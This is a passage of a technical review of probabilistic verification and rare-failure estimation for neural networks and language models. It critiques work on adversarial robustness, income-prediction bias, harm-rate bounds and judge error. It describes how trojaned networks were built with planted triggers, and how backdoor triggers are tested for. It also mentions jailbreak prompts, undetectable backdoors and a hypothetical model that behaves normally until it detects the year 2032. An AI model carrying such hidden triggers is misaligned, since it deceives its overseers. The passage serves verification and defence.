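The plain network has fewer estimated adversarial inputs in 11 of the 16 comparisons, which Baluta and colleagues take as confirmation of the earlier suggestion. But the counter's guarantee does not establish which network has fewer in any of the 16. If the counter reports 561 for one network and 960 for another, the first true count could be as high as 1,010 (561 × 1.8) and the second as low as 533 (960 ÷ 1.8), so the order could be reversed. Provided both true counts are within their ranges, the order is certain only if one estimate is more than 1.8²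 = 3.24 times the other. The largest ratio between a plain and a hardened network here is 1.86.

Averaging weakens the formal guarantee. Each figure combines 30 counts, and each count can fall outside its range with probability up to 0.2. If these errors are independent, the chance that all 30 counts are in range could be as low as 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%.

The actual errors are probably much smaller than the guarantee allows. When Baluta and colleagues varied ε on three of the bias questions, the counts changed by at most about 10%. If the robustness counts vary as little, only three of the 16 differences are small enough to doubt, and the plain network does better in ten of the other 13. But nearly a quarter of the NPAQ estimates that Zhang and colleagues checked were off by more than a factor of 1.8.

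Checking every case directly could have settled this. An image of 100 pixels has only 5,051 versions within two pixel flips (the original, 100 with one flip and 4,950 with two), so testing every version of all 30 images on all 20 networks would take about three million runs of very small networks.

Winning 11 out of 16 comparisons would be weak evidence even if the counts were exact. If each side were equally likely to win each comparison, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The comparisons also aren't independent, because each plain network appears in four of them. The results vary by network too. The plain version wins all four comparisons for the 100-unit network but loses three of four for the largest.

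Adversarial training and P1 also treat flips differently. The training teaches a network to withstand flips chosen to fool it, while P1 gives every possible flip equal weight. A network could therefore become better at withstanding the chosen flips and still do worse on P1.

### Trojans on test images and on all inputs

The trojan property, P2, is "x carries the trigger and gets the attacker's label":

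xⱼ = tⱼ for every pixel j in M, and f(x) = ℓ

M is the set of pixels the trigger covers, t is the trigger pattern and ℓ is the label the attacker wants. People usually evaluate a trojan by stamping the trigger on a set of test images and recording how often the network outputs ℓ. Baluta and colleagues wanted to know whether the trojan succeeds as often across all inputs with the trigger.

"Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Use in Security Analysis" adapted a published attack that selects the units with the strongest incoming weights and designs a trigger to activate them. Because all the weights in a binarized network are equally strong, the adapted attack selected inner units at random and found a trigger by gradient descent. It then retrained the network, with access to 10,000 clean images, to output a target digit on triggered images and the correct digit on clean ones.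 Four networks and five target digits gave 20 trojaned networks, each saved after 1, 10 and 30 passes through the data. Fixing the trigger's pixels left 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, and NPAQ finished 55 of the 60 counts, one for each saved version.

The two measures sometimes agree and sometimes differ enormously, as these four snapshots show.

| Units in each inner layer | Target digit | Passes | Success on test images | Success on all triggered inputs |
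| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 74.20% | 70.31% |
| 100 | 9 | 30 | 77.70% | 0.19% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 4 | 30 | 82.47% | 0.82% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5 | 30 | 11.96% | 25.39% |

An attacker might keep whichever of the three snapshots does best on test images. That snapshot also had the highest count in only 10 of the 20 cases. Picking at random would match in about seven, and in one of the ten matches only one of the three counts had finished. In the ten mismatches, the highest count was between 1.4 and 64 times the count for the snapshot the attacker would keep. Three of these ratios are above 3.24, so the guarantee covers them. If the counts are actually accurate to about 10%, all ten mismatches are genuine.

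The divergence arises because setting each free pixel at random almost always produces static, so very few of the 2⁹⁶ inputs resemble digits. The retraining uses digits, with and without the trigger, and does not directly constrain how the network labels static. Those labels can therefore shift either way as training goes on. For the 100-unit network with target 9, success on test images rose from 54% to 62% to 78% over the three snapshots, while the share of all triggered inputs classified as 9 rose from 2.29% to 12.11% and then fell to 0.19%.

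Baluta and colleagues also published no counts for the networks before the attack, so there is no baseline for judging the trojan's effect. A clean network has to give static some label too, and it may favour one digit. That could explain why the share, averaged over the networks and snapshots, was about 20% when the target was 5 and about 3% when it was 9. If a clean network already labels a fifth of all static as 5, the trojan did not cause most of the 25.39% in the table.

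Baluta's 2023 thesis adds that an attack meant to maximise the number of affected inputs will fail on most triggered inputs outside the test distribution. The counts support this, since the share of triggered inputs on which the attack worked was below half in 54 of the 55 completed counts. But a low share is little evidence of how dangerous the trojan is, because someone who stamps a trigger on a digit needs the trojan to work on digits.

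### Bias in predicted income

The bias properties compare two records, u and v, that are identical except for one sensitive feature, such as gender. The network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year ("high") or not ("low").

- P3: f(u) = f(v), so the change makes no difference.
- P4: f(u) is high and f(v) is low.
- P5: f(u) is low and f(v) is high.

Baluta and colleagues trained four networks on census records and counted all three properties for marital status, gender and race. The table uses the dataset's category names and gives the share of record pairs for which the prediction rises or falls when the feature changes as shown.

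| Units in each inner layer | Married → divorced: rises / falls | Female → male: rises / falls | White → Black: rises / falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.00% / 10.78% | 9.13% / 2.07% | 5.57% / 9.16% |
| 50, 20 | 4.09% / 20.07% | 18.69% / 6.58% | 14.34% / 8.63% |
| 100, 50 | 4.37% / 21.93% | 9.34% / 12.11% | 6.24% / 18.58% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 3.81% / 13.75% | 5.84% / 10.19% | 5.84% / 10.35% |

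On average, changing one sensitive feature changed about 19% of the predictions. According to the paper's text, changing marital status from married to divorced moves the prediction from low to high in all four networks, but in the paper's table, this change lowers predictions far more often than it raises them. The sentence in the text is probably a mistake, because the headings above follow the text's own description of the gender and race columns.

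These results provide a check on NPAQ's accuracy. Exactly one of P3, P4 and P5 is true of any pair, so their shares must add up to 100%. NPAQ estimated each share separately, and the sums range from 98.4% to 103.05%. P3 has by far the largest share, usually around 80%, so even a 10% error in its estimate would normally show up in the sum. The errors for these formulae were therefore probably a few percent, far below the 80% error that the guarantee allows.

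The 3.24 rule alone settles the direction of the bias in five of the 12 cases: marital status in all four networks, and gender in the 100-unit network. The marital-status finding, which the text reverses, is therefore the best supported. If the errors are as small as the sums suggest, the other seven directions are also right, and the effects of gender and race vary between networks. Changing "female" to "male" raises the predicted income more often than it lowers it in two networks and does the opposite in the other two. Changing "White" to "Black" lowers it more often in three networks and raises it more often in one. These differences appear even though all four networks were trained on the same data, so an audit of one would be a poor guide to bias in another.

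### Would random sampling have been enough?

Baluta and colleagues chose counting over random sampling because of rare events, but few of the events in their case studies are rare. Estimating a share of 19% to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,600 random inputs. The same precision for the smallest trojan share they report, 0.15%, takes about 256,000. Networks of this size can process that many inputs in seconds, while many of the counts took hours.

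Counting keeps its advantage over sampling where a share is exactly zero. The 125 robustness formulae with no solutions meet that condition, but they cover few enough images to check directly. The best candidate is the 0.00% for marital status. If NPAQ's count was zero, then (up to the error probability δ) the 100-unit network never predicts a higher income for a divorced person than for an otherwise identical married one, a claim no feasible sample could support. But the shares are printed to two decimal places, so 0.00% could also mean one in a hundred thousand.

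### Which inputs the counts describe

The paper describes the bias figures as percentages of individuals. They are percentages of all valid combinations of 66 bits, and a teenager with a doctorate counts for as much as a typical office worker. The dataset has 48,842 real records. Changing the sensitive feature in each one and running the network again would give the rate for actual people, almost at once. The two rates could differ as widely as the two measures of trojan success did. (Neither would detect bias that works through a related feature, such as occupation, because the comparison holds everything else fixed.)

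Uniform counting is most defensible for the digit images, where the inputs are at least close to real ones. A faulty sensor that flips pixels at random would produce just such changes. If each of the 100 pixels flips independently with probability q, then all images with the same number of flips are equally likely, and the violation probability is

p = Σᵣ C(100, r) · qʳ · (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁻ʳ · sᵣ

where sᵣ is the share of images with exactly r flips that the network mislabels and C(100, r) is the number of ways to choose r pixels. Separate counts for each r would therefore give the failure rate for any level of noise without a new run of the counter. An attacker who chooses which pixels to flip is a different matter, and so is a distribution over whole images or census records, which has no such simple form.

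Those cases need weighted counting, but Baluta reported in 2023 that this was still difficult because the available weighted counters could not handle formulae of this kind. To learn how a network behaved on real digits or real people, an analyst would have had to test it on a sample of them.

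## Testing whether failures stay below a threshold

In 2020 Baluta and colleagues built PROVERO, a tool that makes threshold decisions by sampling. It returns "yes" if p is at most the limit θ and "no" if p is above θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. Because it needs only the network's outputs on independently drawn inputs (black-box access), it works on any type of network and with any input distribution it can sample from. The network's outputs may even be random, as long as one output does not affect the next. This let Baluta and colleagues test networks with up to 50 million units, far larger than NPAQ can handle. They also report a large reduction in the number of samples, but a textbook binomial test would have needed even fewer.

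### The cost of estimating p directly

The simplest approach is to run the network on N inputs, compute the share p̂ that violate the property, and answer "yes" if p̂ ≤ θ + η/2. To choose N, Baluta and colleagues use Chernoff bounds, which limit the chance that p̂ is far from p:

Pr[p̂ ≥ p + a] ≤ exp(−Na²/3p) and Pr[p̂ ≤ p − a] ≤ exp(−Na²/2p)

Here a is η/2. If nothing is known about p, we must assume the worst case, p = 1, which gives N = 12 ln(1/δ)/η². With η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is 12 × 4.605 × 10⁶, or about 55 million samples. Baluta and colleagues put the running time for a 152-layer image network at over 1,083 hours on a graphics processor.

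Most of this effort is wasted if p is far from the limit. A few hundred samples are enough to show that a network that fails on 30% of inputs exceeds a limit of 10%.

### How PROVERO narrows the question

PROVERO's basic step is a test that takes two values, θ₁ < θ₂, and uses one set of samples to decide between p ≤ θ₁ and p > θ₂. It answers "yes" if p̂ is at most a cut-off t between the two values. The hardest cases are p = θ₁ and p just above θ₂. Setting the Chernoff bound for each of them equal to δ gives

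t − θ₁ = √(3θ₁ ln(1/δ)/N) and θ₂ − t = √(2θ₂ ln(1/δ)/N)

Adding these and solving for N gives the sample size:

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² · ln(1/δ) / (θ₂ − θ₁)²

Wide intervals take fewer samples to test, because N falls with the square of the width, so PROVERO starts with the widest interval on each side of the limit. It answers "yes" if the test on (0, θ) returns "yes", and "no" if the test on (θ + η, 1) returns "no". Otherwise, it halves both intervals, keeping the ends nearest the limit fixed, and tests again. It skips any interval no wider than η, and once both are that narrow, it runs a final test on (θ, θ + η).

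Each test can give a wrong answer, so PROVERO divides δ equally among the largest possible number of tests to keep the sum of their error probabilities at or below δ. That number is n = 3 + log₂(θ/η) + log₂((1 − θ − η)/η), where a negative logarithm counts as 0. For θ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, n is about 19.5, and dividing δ makes each test 64% longer.

Baluta and colleagues give the example of a network whose true p is 0.3, with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and intervals chosen for illustration. Testing (0.03, 0.06) takes 2,139 samples. About 642 should be violations, far above the cut-off of 93, so the answer is "no". This shows only that p is above 0.03, which leaves the original question open. Testing (0.15, 0.25) takes 875 samples, with about 262 violations expected and a cut-off of 173. The answer is again "no", which puts p above 0.15, so PROVERO can stop. The formula gives a total of 3,014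 samples for the two tests, while the paper reports 4,246. Both totals are far below 55 million.

The guarantee can fail by a small margin because the first Chernoff bound holds only when a is no larger than p, and the early tests above the limit break this condition. For their largest networks, Baluta and colleagues used θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. With these settings, PROVERO first tests (0.002, 1) with 17 samples and answers "no" if it finds even one violation. If p is exactly 0.001, this happens with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁷, or 1.7%, so the first test alone exceeds the allowed 1% error probability. Using exact binomial probabilities would fix this.

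### Results on 38 networks

Baluta and colleagues tried PROVERO on 33 networks that classify handwritten digits and five that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The property was "a changed image gets a wrong label", with changes drawn uniformly from those within a distance r, so p was the adversarial density. PROVERO handled 36,971 combinations of network, image and r within time limits of 10 minutes for digits and 33 minutes for photographs. It gave no verdict in under 5% of the digit cases and under 2% of the others. (The published algorithm always ends in "yes" or "no", so the source of these cases is unclear.)

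PROVERO was compared with ERAN, then one of the most scalable yes/no verifiers. ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet networks. On the digit networks, it was inconclusive for more than half of the images once r exceeded 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while PROVERO gave a verdict in over 95% of the cases that ERAN left open. But ERAN attempts to prove a much stronger property, that no change within r alters the label. A "yes" from PROVERO at θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001 means only, with 99% confidence, that at most 11 in 10,000 random changes within r alter the label. It doesn't settle whether the network is safe against an attacker who chooses the change.

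PROVERO can also check defences that ERAN cannot analyse, such as PixelDP, which adds random noise inside the network and certifies, for each image, a distance within which the label is safe. For 25 photographs, PROVERO returned "yes" even at five times the certified distance. Baluta and colleagues conclude that fewer than 1% of changes at that distance are adversarial. But θ and η were both 0.01, so the test supports only a limit of θ + η, or 2%.

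PROVERO also provides a measure of robustness called adversarial hardness, which is the largest r at which it still returns "yes" for a given image, with θ = η = 0.001. This measure correlated with the smallest change that two well-known attacks, PGD and C&W, needed to fool the same network. The average correlation was 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for C&W, even though both attacks use the network's weights, which PROVERO cannot access.

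Baluta and colleagues suggest using hardness to compare the robustness of two networks, but the correlations do not test this. Each correlation is computed over 25 images in a single network, so it shows that images that are hard to attack at random tend to be hard to attack deliberately. Hardness and the attacks could still rank two networks differently, even if the correlation were high in both. For C&W, the correlations range from 0.39 to 0.99. With 25 images, a correlation of 0.39 is not significant at the 1% level, although the paper reports that level for every network.

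### Were the savings real?

According to Baluta and colleagues, PROVERO needed 27 times fewer samples than direct estimation on the digit networks at θ = η = 0.01, and 687 times fewer at θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001. For the ImageNet networks they report about 74 times fewer, which is probably an underestimate. That figure is based on averages of 645,000 to 745,000 samples, but one run at those settings can use at most 177,452, so the averages look like totals over the four values of r.

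The 687-fold saving comes from comparing 80,424 samples, PROVERO's average, with 55 million. A fixed binomial test does better than both. Draw 12,000 inputs and answer "yes" if at most five violate the property. When p is this small, the number of violations is very nearly Poisson-distributed with mean m = 12,000p, so

Pr[at most 5 violations] ≈ e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + m⁴/24 + m⁵/120)

- For p = 0.0001, m = 1.2 and the probability is 0.3012 × 3.3151 = 0.9985. The test wrongly answers "no" 0.15% of the time.
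- For p = 0.0011, m = 13.2 and the probability is 1.8506 × 10⁻⁶ × 5,089.2 = 0.0094. The test wrongly answers "yes" 0.94% of the time.

Both errors are below 1%, as PROVERO promises for the same two values of p.

| Method (θ = 0.0001, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01) | Samples |
| --- | --- |
| Direct estimation | 55 million |
| PROVERO, average | 80,424 |
| PROVERO's final test, run alone with the full δ | 18,996 |
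| Fixed binomial test | 12,000 |

The adaptive search made PROVERO slower in these experiments. Because θ was never larger than η, PROVERO skipped all the intervals below the limit and could stop early only with a "no". A "yes" required ten failed attempts to show that p was too high (53,557 samples) and then the final test (29,564 samples), for a total of 83,121. The median was also 83,121, so at least half of the runs went through every test.

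The binomial test can also stop early, after a sixth violation, because the answer is then certain to be "no". Reaching that point takes about 20 samples on average if p = 0.3.

An adaptive method saves more samples when η is much smaller than θ. With θ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, a fixed test with 1% errors needs about two million samples, but far fewer are enough to show that a network with p = 0.3 exceeds the threshold. If p is close to the threshold, an adaptive method also needs many samples, and Baluta's 2023 analysis of PROVERO confirms that the worst-case number still grows as 1/η².

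### When no failure turns up

The cheapest threshold test accepts a network only if a sample contains no violations at all. If the violation probability is p, then N samples are all clean with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This is at most δ once N reaches about ln(1/δ)/p, which is the zero-failure rule. For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is very close to 3, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean samples. (PROVERO's test on (0, θ) is this rule with twice as many samples.)

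A rule that allows no violations often rejects good networks. Ruling out p = 0.0011 with 99% confidence takes only 4,187 clean samples, but a network with p = 0.0001 has a 66% chance of passing. The 12,000-sample test accepts the same network 99.85% of the time because it tolerates five violations.

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to language models that have to read every event in a very long input correctly. Showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes at least 299 inputs, all flawless, since 0.05^(1/299) = 0.990031. Allowing one failure raises the number to 473. Each input holds about 43,700 events, so a flawless run covers 13 million of them. But errors within one input may be related, so the certificate is based only on the 299 independent inputs. The seeds that generate the inputs are fixed before the run so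 that a tester can't keep drawing new sets until one happens to be flawless.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities to give the range of p compatible with any observed number of failures. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it to certify control policies from test episodes and rejects the common normal approximation, which is unreliable when p is near 0. The simplest version of that approximation gives a margin of error of zero whenever no runs fail, even in a sample of only ten. *AgentAssay* (2026) tests AI agents against a required pass rate and uses Clopper–Pearson to prove that an agent below that rate rarely passes the test. In practice it uses the Wilson interval, which is only approximately as reliable, so the proof does not quite apply to its results.

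### Testing for an unknown trigger

Threshold tests can also help when a trojan's trigger is unknown. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) uses one to show that no trigger of a given size works on more than a chosen share of images, such as 90%.

Suppose a trigger works on at least 90% of images. It then works on all five images in a random batch with probability at least 0.9⁵, or about 59%. So at most 41% of batches can be "safe", meaning that no trigger works on the whole batch. For each batch, Pham and Sun's tool lets the pixels under the trigger take any value, bounds the network's outputs, and tries to prove the batch safe. If it succeeds for clearly more than 41% of batches, then no 90% trigger exists, up to statistical error.

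They decide when to stop with a sequential test, which compares two hypotheses after every batch and ends when the results favour one strongly enough. In their example, the hypotheses are that 42% or 40% of batches are safe, and the tool had to prove 95 batches safe in a row to rule out a trigger for the digit 0. It needed that many only because the hypotheses are so close together. If a 90% trigger existed, each random batch would be safe with probability at most 0.41, so six would all be safe with probability at most 0.41⁶, or about 0.5%. Checking six batches and accepting the network if all were safe would therefore have given 99% confidence in a fraction of the time. Running time mattered because many of their runs hit a limit of two or ten hours.

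Pham and Sun ran the full test on six small digit networks with a 3 × 3-pixel trigger. With batches of five and a success rate of 90%, they verified three networks for all ten target digits and a fourth for nine. In one untampered network, the tool found triggers for two digits, each of which worked on at least 80% of images. Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks with a planted trigger. The attack succeeded in 33 of these, and the tool recovered the exact trigger in all 33.

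A successful verification covers only triggers up to the chosen size that look the same and sit in the same place on every image. Pham and Sun leave triggers that vary with the image out of scope. Other backdoors have no such simple form. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes one that lets whoever trained the network produce adversarial examples at will.

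### Compressed networks

Developers often shrink a network to fit a small device by rounding its weights or deleting units, and then need to know that it still behaves like the original. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) certifies that the two networks' outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance on at least a given share of the inputs near a chosen one, such as 99.99%.

SimCert answers a threshold question without sampling. It computes two linear functions of the input that enclose the difference between the networks, then uses Bernstein's inequality to limit how often that difference can exceed the tolerance. Earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of a quantity. Bernstein's also uses the variance, which helps here because the two networks usually differ by a small, steady amount. As a result, the certified region around an input had a radius 44% to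 64% larger on digit networks and 7% to 13% larger on networks with some units deleted. On the networks with deleted units, certifying 99.99% of inputs enlarged the radius by 9% to 20% compared with certifying all of them, as a yes/no verifier must.

These bounds can be very loose. In a one-variable example from the paper, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the outputs agree with probability at least 0.139, and Bernstein's raises this to 0.236. Computing the probability directly from the same two linear functions gives 0.778. If some chance of error is acceptable, sampling is an alternative that takes little computation. By the zero-failure rule, about 46,000 runs of both networks without a discrepancy would establish at least 99.99% agreement with 99% confidence.

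### Language models and imperfect judges

A language model's response to a fixed prompt is usually random, so one can sample many responses and apply the same tests. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals to bound the probability of a harmful response. If n responses are all harmless, the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where 1 − α is the confidence level. After 1,000 harmless responses, for example, the probability of harm is at most 0.53% with 99% confidence. The lower limit stays at zero until a harmful response appears. In the paper's example, no harmful responses appeared at a low temperature (a setting that makes responses less varied), but four appeared at a higher temperature and made the limits jump.

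A result for one prompt is weak evidence about other prompts. *Lumos* (2025) bounds the probability of a safe answer when a prompt is combined with jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safety training. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the probability was at least 75% on six of ten prompts and at most 21% on three others. The average bounds, 52% and 76%, are not representative of either group.

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether a response is a failure. With thousands of responses, the labels often come from another language model acting as a judge, and the judge makes mistakes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this by having people label a small sample. Suppose the judge flags a share c of real failures and a share f of good responses. A model that fails at exactly the limit θ will then have a flagged share of

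θ′ = f + (c − f)θ

The test compares the share the judge flags with θ′, after subtracting a margin for the uncertainty in c, f and the flagged share.

Suppose the limit is 25%, the judge has c = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and the data are 10,000 judged responses and 100 human labels, 25 of which are failures. Then θ′ is 26.25%, and the margin for 95% confidence lowers the cut-off to 22.2%. To pass, a model needs a true failure rate of about 20% or less. About 97% of the variance behind the margin comes from the 100 human labels, so having the judge label more responses would hardly reduce the margin. In experiments on toxic and unsafe text, Feng and colleagues found that the judge must be good enough for their test to beat one that uses only the human labels.

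When failures are rare, most of the responses the judge flags are false alarms. With the same judge and a limit of 0.1%, even a perfect model would have 5% of its responses flagged, and θ′ would be only 5.085%. To distinguish these two rates, estimating f precisely enough would alone take about 178,000 human-labelled good responses. It would be far easier to have people check 3,000 responses directly and apply the zero-failure rule. Feng and colleagues' error guarantee also relies on normal approximations, which they acknowledge may lose precision when failures are rare.

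Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER, which uses the model's token probabilities to compute bounds that hold with certainty, certifies a larger number of risky prompts than a sampling verifier, with less computation. Sampling also becomes impractical when the limit has to be very low. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a service that handles ten requests a second and would need a bound of around 10⁻⁹. Establishing that bound with the zero-failure rule would take three billion responses with no failures.

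## Estimating failures too rare to sample

A failure with a probability of one in a billion per response would still occur two or three times a day in a service that answers 2.5 billion messages a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) that ChatGPT reportedly receives at least that many. A million random draws have a 0.1% chance of including such a failure, so plain sampling will nearly always estimate its probability as zero, just as it would for a failure a thousand times rarer. The relative error of a plain estimate from N draws is about 1/√(Np), where p is the probability of failure, so measuring this probability to within 10% takes around 100 billion draws.

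Multi-level splitting and importance sampling can estimate such small probabilities with far fewer samples, because they concentrate on inputs that fail or nearly fail. They can also miss a whole group of failures without any sign of it.

### Multi-level splitting

Splitting needs a score s(x) that measures how close an input x is to violating the property. For a classifier, Webb and colleagues take the network's highest score for any other label and subtract its score for the original label. The property is violated when s(x) reaches 0. A series of rising levels L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ, with Lₖ = 0, breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones:

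p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ Lₖ₋₁)

The adaptive version that they use chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N inputs from the input distribution and score them.
2. Set the level at the score that the best 10% of them reach, or at 0 if that score is above 0.
3. Discard the inputs below the level, and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Change each copy slightly at random, many times over, rejecting any change that takes it below the level. (A further acceptance rule, called Metropolis–Hastings, keeps the copies distributed as the original inputs above that level would be.)
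5. Repeat from step 2 until the level is 0, then multiply the shares that survived.

If no input violates the property, the level never reaches 0. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a preset limit, and estimate the probability of a violation as zero.

Suppose there are nine levels, each with a probability of 0.1, and 1,000 samples at each level. The estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. The estimated probability at each level has a relative standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000)/0.1, or 9.5%. If the nine errors are independent, their squares add up, and the relative error of the product is about 3 × 9.5%, or 28%. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion draws to match that error. Splitting uses only 9,000 samples, but it has to run the network after every small change to a copy. With 1,000 changes per copy, it needs about 8 million runs.

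Errors in the same direction compound faster. If the copies stay too close to their starting points, every share could be 10% too high, and the product of the nine shares would then be 1.1⁹, or about 2.4, times its true value.

Missing a region of violations can cause a much larger error. Suppose that the violations counted above lie at the top of a gentle slope in the score. A second group of violations has a probability of one in a million, but low-scoring inputs surround it and small changes cannot cross them. The first 1,000 draws miss this group 99.9% of the time. The samples then climb the slope, and the run returns about 10⁻⁹, a thousandth of the true value. In the other 0.1% of runs, one sample starts inside the second group, its copies replace the other samples, and the run returns about 10⁻³. The average over very many runs is about right, so the estimator can be unbiased even though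 almost every run is badly wrong. Even thirty runs would all return about 10⁻⁹ with 97% probability.

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a six-input network that predicted whether two cars would collide, using 500 properties whose yes/no answers were already known. Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties that have one, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed the eight rarest. A typical splitting run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. The two methods agreed on an image network with about two million parameters, but only where failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

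The estimates also showed a side effect of robustness training. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit-recognition network as it was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel's brightness. Failures became rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 they started to become more common after about 20 passes through the data.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the switch. Let D(x) be the probability of input x under the real distribution and G(x) its probability under the proposal. The estimate from N draws is

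p̂ = (1/N) Σ v(xᵢ) · D(xᵢ)/G(xᵢ)

where v is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a network fails on a single input, which has a real probability of one in a million, and that the proposal picks it 20% of the time. If it turns up 210 times in 1,000 draws, then

- weight = 0.000001/0.2 = 0.000005
- estimate = 210 × 0.000005/1,000 = 0.00000105

Plain sampling would need about 250 million draws for the same precision.

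Now suppose the network also fails on a second input, with a real probability of one in 100,000, which the proposal picks only once in ten million draws. The true p is now 11 times its earlier value, but nearly every set of 1,000 draws gives the same estimate as before. If one of the draws did pick the second input, its weight of 100 would raise the estimate to about 0.1. A good proposal must therefore cover all the important failures, which is hard to ensure without knowing where they are.

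### One-token failures in language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) study a simplified version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Wu and Hilton always take the token with the highest logit, so only the input is random. They estimate how often one chosen target token has the highest logit when the input is random.

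The experiments used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions that draw each token independently, such as random English words. Running each model on 4.3 billion inputs per distribution gave reference values for the probabilities. The targets had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about 65,536 model runs, which is too few for plain sampling to find most targets even once.

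Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the target and apply importance sampling:

- ITGIS makes tokens more likely if they tend to raise the target's logit, treating each position in the input separately.
- MHIS takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can also exploit combinations of tokens.

The other two extrapolate from the model's ordinary behaviour without finding a single input that produces the target:

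- GLD fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.
- QLD records the model's activations (the numbers its units compute) just before the output. It splits each set of activations into a part along one important direction and a remainder, then pairs every part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target.

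Both search methods beat both extrapolation methods on average at all three model sizes. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the other two.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because search fails when the triggering input is too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. In his 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton described a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. He argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising than black-box methods.

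### Splitting on activations

QLD's pairing is valid only if the two parts are independent. The method rescales the activations so that the parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still be linked at their extremes. Suppose the target occurs only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large enough on one input in 10,000. Pairing them gives an estimate of 10⁻⁸, but the true probability could be anywhere from zero, if the two are never large together, to 10⁻⁴, if they always are. Wu and Hilton found that QLD stopped improving with more samples while it was still worse than search, and attributed this to the independence assumption. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, made the same criticism and found that QLD mostly overestimates, especially for the rarest targets.

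Their alternative, GA-AMLS, applies splitting to language models. Splitting requires small changes to samples, which tokens don't allow, so GA-AMLS changes the activations instead. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. To keep the changed activations plausible, the method uses the gradient of a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs.

They also propose a new way to score estimates. Wu and Hilton gave an estimate e of a true probability p a loss of p/e − ln(p/e) − 1, which is infinite when e is 0. They avoided this by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, which requires knowing the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's loss needs no correction. Before weighting, it is

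∫ (t − p)(t + c)⁻ᵃ dt, from t = p to t = e

The small constant c keeps the loss finite when e is 0, and a sets the penalty for underestimates. Multiplying by pᵃ⁻² makes the loss for a given relative error about the same at every p. With c = 0 and a = 2, this is Wu and Hilton's loss, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. With a = 1.5, both losses are 3.0. The loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an estimator minimises its average loss by reporting its actual best estimate.

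The table gives average losses for the models with one, two and four layers. The two columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

| Method | Wu and Hilton, after correction | Parulekar and Liu, a = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLD | 2.36 / 2.50 / 2.48 | not tested |
| QLD | 1.70 / 2.09 / 2.16 | 67 / 54 / 47 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 / 1.70 / 1.92 | 225 / 443 / 707 |
| MHIS | 1.55 / 1.65 / 1.48 | 456 / 453 / 380 |
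| GA-AMLS | not tested | 17 / 51 / 28 |

QLD now beats both search methods, the reverse of the 2024 result. The treatment of zeros is probably the main reason. Search often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and returns zero, which the 2024 correction replaced with a small positive number. With the value of c used here, a zero costs about 30 when p is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 when p is 10⁻⁵. (Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the QLD code, which improved its results.)

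The best method also depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized. At a = 2, QLD beats GA-AMLS at every model size because its errors are mostly overestimates. Some reference values are imprecise. A target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the least reliable reference values, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at a = 1.5, although it kept its advantage among the rarer targets that remained.

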